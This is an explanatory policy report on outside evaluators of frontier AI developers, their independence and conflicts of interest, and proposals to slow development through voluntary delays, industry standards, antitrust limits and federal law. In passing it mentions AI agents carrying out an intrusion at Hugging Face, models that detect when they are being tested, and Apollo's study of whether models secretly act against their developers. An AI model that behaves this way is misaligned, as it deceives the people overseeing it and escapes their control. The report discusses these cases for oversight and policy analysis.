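METR's funding already resembles part of the Gujarat reform. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, although developers give it free use of their models. Developers therefore can't threaten to stop paying it fees. Donations fund METR, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its donors may have their own bias, though, because people who fund research on the dangers of AI may be more willing to believe alarming results.

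But developers still choose METR and can decline to invite it back. METR and Redwood stood by the findings in their report on the Hugging Face intrusion, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting it. Random assignment in Gujarat removed this kind of pressure, because a factory could not pick a more lenient auditor the next time.

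Other AI evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies they examine. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and to form a joint group that would help customers adopt it. Accenture therefore makes money when businesses trust Claude, and a harsh report from Faculty could cost it sales.

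Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, and that independence is critical. There is no sign that Faculty has softened a finding. But according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to be independent of the developer, for instance by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. A partnership that earns money for the evaluator's owner may technically meet those criteria, but it creates much the same conflict of interest.

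Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similar. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it deserves less weight than a report written for the public.

Developers could copy the Gujarat fund fairly easily. Each could pay a fixed annual share to a body that none of them controlled, which could then pay the evaluators and decide where to send them. In the worked model, two firms that could not afford an evaluator alone were better off splitting the bill. A shared fund would also prevent evaluators from earning more by pleasing a particular developer.

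It would probably work less well than it did in Gujarat, though. Pollution has a legal limit and engineers can measure it again, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, which gave the worst polluters a reason to act on an honest report.

### Rules that apply to every company

Brundage and colleagues propose several other protections for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. Standard terms would stop a developer from shopping for the most lenient auditor. A nonprofit body with government backing would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board does for accountants who audit listed companies.

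The autumn agreements include none of these mechanisms. Each company negotiated its own terms, and OpenAI gave different terms to each of its four evaluators. The White House accord calls for companies to accept independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. Readers therefore cannot assume that favourable reports on two developers reflect equally thorough evaluations.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second soon for the companies closest to the frontier. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company says, and assess the company as a whole. METR's access to Anthropic's systems and staff seems sufficient for much of this. OpenAI's evaluators each have a narrower task, so their work looks closer to the first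 level. If evaluators stated the level in every report, customers and officials would know how much confidence to place in it.

Common rules would also spread the burden. Brundage and colleagues warn that voluntary audits put careful firms at a disadvantage, and METR's November report fits that warning well. Anthropic spent considerable researcher time on the study, then faced headlines about how fast it was moving after it had called for a slowdown. OpenAI or Google might have been speeding up just as much, but METR had not published a comparable study of either. Another company seeing this could reasonably decide to let someone else be studied first.

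METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how a shared procedure could reduce that problem. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one covering all of them. It designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, not tied to model releases.

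When several firms go through the same assessment at once, no single firm attracts all the attention, and each learns something about the others. But the participants decided which private information METR could disclose. A developer could also decline to take part, and in most places can still do so until laws on mandatory audits take effect.

Even with common rules, few organisations know enough to evaluate developers from the inside, and the developers compete to hire the same experts. Apollo has assigned six people to OpenAI. METR has six at Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would make the shortage worse. It would also prevent the comparisons that make evidence useful to the whole industry, since an evaluator who has seen only one company's safeguards can't say whether they are better than its rivals'.

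The developers' fear of leaks is reasonable, however. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be a very attractive target, so some of the money for evaluation will have to go to security.

### Whether the tests are good enough

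Even an evaluator with full independence and access has to rely on today's tests, which critics doubt can support strong claims about safety. As Bengio and colleagues warned, models increasingly detect when they are being tested. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood admitted that researchers lacked good ways to understand what groups of AI agents were doing and trying to achieve. He said the AI tools his team used to read the records often missed key details or gave wrong and overconfident answers.

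A favourable test result can be weak evidence that a model is safe. If 10 in every 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches half of those without flagging any sound model, then 95 models pass and five of them are still dangerous. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. A test that caught nine of the ten would lower it to about 1%.

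The same arithmetic also suggests the best reply. In this example, a model that fails certainly has the flaw, so even a mediocre test can give a developer a good reason to stop. Evaluators can find particular faults even if they can't certify that a model has none. For its May review of Anthropic, METR had to judge only whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, and did not need to know how dangerous the models were.

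Embedded evaluators may be better at detecting weakened commitments than at judging whether a model is safe, because checking whether a company has kept a promise is often easier. Records and interviews can show whether staff ran a test, how long they spent on it and who approved the release, even if nobody knows how much the test proves. Anthropic's agreement lets METR report on the company's practices as well as its risks. OpenAI's first assessments focus on how models behave and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they will reveal less about whether the company follows its own policy.

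Apollo's plan for OpenAI is a sensible way to work within these limits. It divides the question of whether models might secretly act against their developers into four claims: training did not encourage such behaviour, demanding tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it inside the company, and their reasoning would reveal it. Evidence could disprove any one of these claims without settling the others. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess.

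The remaining danger is that customers or officials will treat a narrow result as a general approval. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit should state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. If a developer is doubling its pace, a report on a model tested in October could be out of date by Christmas.

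## The call to slow down together: antitrust claims and proposals for law

Outside evaluators can report how fast a developer is moving, but they cannot slow down its rivals. A developer that wants the whole industry to slow down can go first and hope others follow, agree with its rivals to slow down together, or ask for a law that binds everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI tried parts of all three in autumn 2026. A firm that slows down alone may lose customers to faster ones, while an agreement may break competition law. Legislation avoids both problems, but no company controls whether it passes.

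### Slowing down alone

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and make the model follow its developers' intentions more closely. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to this work, is moving more than 100 others, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

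According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), no safety incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its staff may not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security research once they have found it safe to run inside the company. Amodei describes the wait as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model would build its own successor without human involvement.

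Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company three months ahead would give up half its lead by waiting six weeks. But customers will notice only in 2027, when the delayed model would otherwise have come out. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Sales in those months therefore can't show whether a developer loses sales by waiting.

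Only Anthropic knew its original schedule, so outsiders have to take its word that there was a delay and that safety was the reason. A company waiting for a shipment of chips could describe the wait in the same way. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and METR's staff inside the company could check. The delay is still better evidence against the temptation claim than OpenAI's September pause, which followed incidents involving its own agents.

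Amodei thinks one careful company can change the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few people have mentioned it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field.

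Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's appeal. The method also probably works better for some practices than others. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Amodei, but a rival that copies a delay gives up time it could have used to catch up.

### What a stock-market listing changes

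Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest listing in history. The money makes a six-week delay easier to afford. But Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can sell if growth slows, and its staff can see the value of their own shares fall.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit. Before the listing, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Shareholders would therefore find it hard to win a lawsuit merely because a delay cost them money. They would have a better case if Anthropic had misled them about the reason for the delay, so the listing also makes a false safety claim riskier for the company.

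The shares rose 5% on the day of Amodei's announcement, after an unsteady first week. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because his essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, as Mynavi News reports.

### The September essay and the White House accord

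Amodei first called for a collective slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to host embedded evaluators, and democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. He put evaluators first because he considered them the key to verifying any promise to slow down (quoted in Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

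Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour and make sure they do not hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors is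 to receive everyone's reports.

The accord contains no promise to slow down. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas Amodei had argued that companies could not control the pace on their own.

It is also not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that it is 308 words long and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and argues that the signatories already had all four layers in place. Each company chooses its own auditor, and there is no common testing method. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees this freedom as an advantage because it avoids the drawbacks of government licensing. The Gujarat experiment gives a reason to disagree, since auditors there reported far more honestly once factories could no longer choose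 them.

The Cato Institute also points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that broke its public promises. The agency could probably act most easily against a company that had not appointed an auditor or a board committee. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the accord does not define the word.

Some important companies are also missing from the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to set safety standards, and in November OpenAI proposed a way to decide when such standards should become stricter.

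### OpenAI's shared measure of progress

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by a number called perplexity. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the token that came next, and lower is better.

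Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores on internal code that the company had kept out of training. The last column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

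| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's methods of monitoring the reasoning models write out before answering.

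Mint's *Explained* reports that he also lists several weaknesses of the measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, shows how much that last weakness matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar scores, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from work done after pretraining. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. Developers near a limit would also have a reason to focus on improvements the limit did not cover.

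An evaluator could solve part of the comparison problem by running every developer's model on the same secret text and scoring them per character, since models divide text into tokens differently. But Reuters noted that the proposal does not say who would verify the scores, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, and no other developer had publicly agreed to the plan when he announced it.

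Checking such a limit means revealing how capable each developer's models are. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that knowledge can lead close rivals to take more risks. An independent evaluator could reduce the danger by reporting only whether each developer was within the limit.

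### The antitrust suit

OpenAI's proposal also faces a legal difficulty, because competitors who agree not to improve their products may be breaking the law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are customers with paid subscriptions.

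Such a claim rests on the theory that competition gives subscribers better products for their money. If four developers agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers may pay the same price for a worse service than they would otherwise have had.

The plaintiffs must show that the companies actually agreed. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors is not enough, because each may have acted for its own reasons. The public evidence of an agreement is thin. Several executives praised a rival's essay, and Altman matched the promise in it to admit evaluators, but the companies went on releasing models. Private messages could show more, but plaintiffs usually see them only after a judge allows the case to proceed, which can take months.

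The companies' most obvious defence is that each made its own decision. They could add that public calls for regulation are lawful even when competitors make them together. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that American competition law did not prevent railways from jointly lobbying for laws that would hurt truckers.

Even a weak case can make lawyers cautious, because a successful plaintiff collects three times the damage. Suppose an agreement cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for three months. The harm would be $30 million, and the companies would owe $90 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees.

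### Sharing evidence and limiting output

American courts generally look at what competitors agreed to do and its effect on competition, and a good cause does not excuse every agreement. Mondaq's *Collective Action Or Collusion?*, an analysis of companies' joint environmental pledges, explains that programmes carry less antitrust risk when each company can decide whether and how to take part and stays free to make its own decisions about prices, products and strategy. For AI developers, that suggests roughly the following risks.

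| What developers do together | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a security flaw | Low |
| Write a common safety test that each may use as it likes | Low |
| Set a common standard and refuse to deal with firms that fail it | Moderate to high |
| Agree to delay their next models by six weeks | High |
| Agree not to train a model beyond a certain perplexity | High |

Sharing safety evidence helps each company improve its own product, which benefits customers. A joint delay, however, removes the rivalry that competition law exists to protect. Sharing evidence can still raise antitrust problems if it includes launch dates or training plans, since each company could use them to slow down without fear of being overtaken.

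In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. The temptation claim is likewise an argument that competition makes a product less safe. AI developers could make that argument to Congress, but a court would probably reject it as a justification for a private agreement to slow down.

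There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using an agreement on pollution controls to delay the technology, although the companies had said they were cooperating for the public's benefit. They settled without admitting guilt.

Recent officials have been no more sympathetic. When the FTC closed an investigation into truck makers' joint environmental commitments in August 2025, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the antitrust laws had no exemption for environmental and social causes. He has also described the AI developers' safety campaign as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to AI Central. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't protect the companies, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue without his permission.

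Companies might therefore want an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law is enough or officials need to give clearer guidance. Existing law is probably enough for sharing evidence, especially if developers first ask the Justice Department to review their plan, as any company may. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption, like the temporary one it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

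An exemption for slowing down would be much harder to defend. It would let companies make an agreement but wouldn't require anyone to join, so a developer that stayed out could take customers from the rest. The public would also have to trust the companies to delay only for safety. A law setting the same limit for every developer would avoid both problems, and the companies could lobby for it together without breaking competition law.

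### Five principles for a law

In June, Amodei called for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 30 November, he set out five principles for a federal law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

The first would require companies to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. Covering unreleased models would close an important gap, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on one.

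Government agencies, or outsiders they approved, would then test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could block its release or stop the company from training or using it. Every frontier developer would also have to host embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees.

Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company whose new model was much more capable than earlier ones would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

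Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than its predecessor. If they have to keep using the old model for 75 days, they lose 15 days of progress, measured at the old pace. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 75 days. The rule would therefore slow research only a little while AI gives modest help, and much more as AI takes over the research. With Anthropic's current 14-day wait, researchers would lose about three days in the first case and 14 in the second.

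Finally, the law would set safety and security standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Officials could stop a company from training or releasing a model that did not meet them. This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic abandoned in February, except that it would also bind rivals, and Anthropic would no longer decide for itself whether it met the standards.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules, according to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on both points. But Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers can write a risk-report requirement that would keep a reluctant company from complying with empty paperwork. He also thinks the calls for testing and auditing should better explain what would happen after a bad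 result.

### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each level of capability, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first level, it would have to show that people could still monitor its models.

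Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", though they gave no figure. They also said that common standards would protect careful developers from falling behind. This is close to the evidence claim, and it comes from a company that says it has had to make decisions without such evidence.

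Amodei's plan is more specific about enforcement. He wants a government agency with the power to block models, while Altman and Brockman write about developers working together and leave society to decide how far AI should surpass people. Developers who tried to set OpenAI's limits by private agreement would face the same antitrust problem as with Pachocki's proposal, but a law could adopt the limits without that problem.

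### State laws and the federal bill

Lawmakers had already passed weaker rules than those Amodei wants.

| Measure | Outside check | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary, under a state scheme for approving evaluators | Passed in September 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required, though a state office oversees developers | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Compulsory every year for large frontier developers | From 2028 |
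| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Compulsory every six months | Not passed |
| Amodei's plan | Compulsory, by the government or outsiders it approves | A proposal |

California's scheme works only if customers or insurers prefer developers that have hired an approved evaluator. New York's law covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the roughly $80 billion Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing.

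The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. By then, an audit designed around 2026 models may miss important risks. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments would suit the pace of development better, though evaluators who are already short of time would have to do twice as many as under a yearly rule.

New York's law and Amodei's plan differ most in what happens after a bad result. In the worked model, evidence keeps firms to their promises only if they lose more by breaking them than they gain. New York's fines are unlikely to deter a leading developer, although the bad publicity might. Under Amodei's plan, officials could stop a release, which would cost the developer far more than the fines. Stopping a safe model by mistake would also do more damage than a mistaken fine.

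President Trump could veto any federal law on audits, as he could the bill for a ban. The accord he signed states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which does not commit him to anything. But audits of existing safeguards would be much easier for him to accept than limits on training.

### Whether large companies would gain

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because smaller ones find it harder to afford. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules or officials that serve its interests. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can more easily pay for compliance and influence common standards.

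The concern is reasonable. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% for one that brings in $100 million. New York's threshold would exempt the smaller company, but one that had just reached $500 million would still spend 4%. AI Central adds that if Congress turned the White House accord into law, the signatories would already have the required committees and audits, while other companies would have to create them.

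Amodei's plan would cover only developers at or near the frontier, and few small companies can afford to train such models. Parts of it would also hurt Anthropic. For example, the waiting period could help competitors catch up, since it applies to models that make a large advance. A company seeking easy rules would usually want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits, but Amodei opposes both.

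Still, Anthropic would have some advantage, because it already has embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by basing requirements on what a model can do and helping new frontier developers pay for their first audits. They could also keep the companies from choosing the standards by themselves. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to examine each rule, but it doesn't show that any of them is unnecessary.

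### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, a political scientist, objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they hindered the company. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the listing. He also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, who are backed by the threat of heavy government fines.

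Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He argues that if evaluators earn a fraction of what their colleagues at Anthropic earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because Andersen took fees from Enron, whereas METR accepts none from developers. But much higher pay at a developer can still attract evaluators whose work is funded by donations. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period between evaluator and developer jobs, which would help.

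In his November essay, Amodei partly answered Karpf's September objection. He called for the government to approve auditors and have the power to block models, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Karpf's objection still applies to everything Anthropic does until such a law exists, because the company can change or end a voluntary arrangement.

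Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries instead about the officials who could shut AI down. He thinks Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling those officials, Freedom Bunker reports. The White House's decision to stop the government's testing centre from publishing its assessments shows that the danger is real. Published reasons, time limits and a right of appeal to a court would make a blocking power harder to abuse. They would also make it slower to use, so officials would need authority to stop an imminent danger first and justify the decision afterwards.

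### China and openly released models

Critics also fear that American limits would help China. Amodei shares this concern and cites it as one reason to reject a complete pause. He estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

The proposed wait could set research back further over time. If a developer produced two major models a year and each would have made research 20% faster, it would lose about 30 days' progress to two 75-day waits. If each model would have doubled the pace of research, the developer would lose about 150 days' progress to the same waits, most of a six-month lead. The rule would therefore slow a dangerous acceleration most when it also gave China the best chance to catch up.

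In reply, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China while seeking an agreement on safety. He welcomed the new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Whether this is enough depends on how well the export controls work and whether China would slow down too. Global Times' reaction to the September essay was discouraging, but a government may still negotiate over a proposal that its newspapers attack.

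Openly released models are a different problem because anyone can download their weights and run them without the developer. A regulator could inspect such a model before an American company released it, but could not recall the copies afterwards. American law could do even less about a model released in China, which someone elsewhere could immediately use to improve another model. Limits on the most capable closed models would still gain time if open models were less capable. Amodei also expects carefully built AI to help defend against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, which is a reason to stay ahead of such models while slowing down.

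### Those who want a ban

Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. After Amodei's November essay, he repeated his call to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A 90-day wait gives researchers time to look for a flaw, but they may not find it, and after the wait the model can help build its successor.

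Amodei replies that a pause would be neither practical nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose benefits such as new medical treatments, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

The argument about authoritarian states is an objection only to a pause that excludes them. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible. Otherwise, his case depends on his confidence that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would find out if this belief was wrong.
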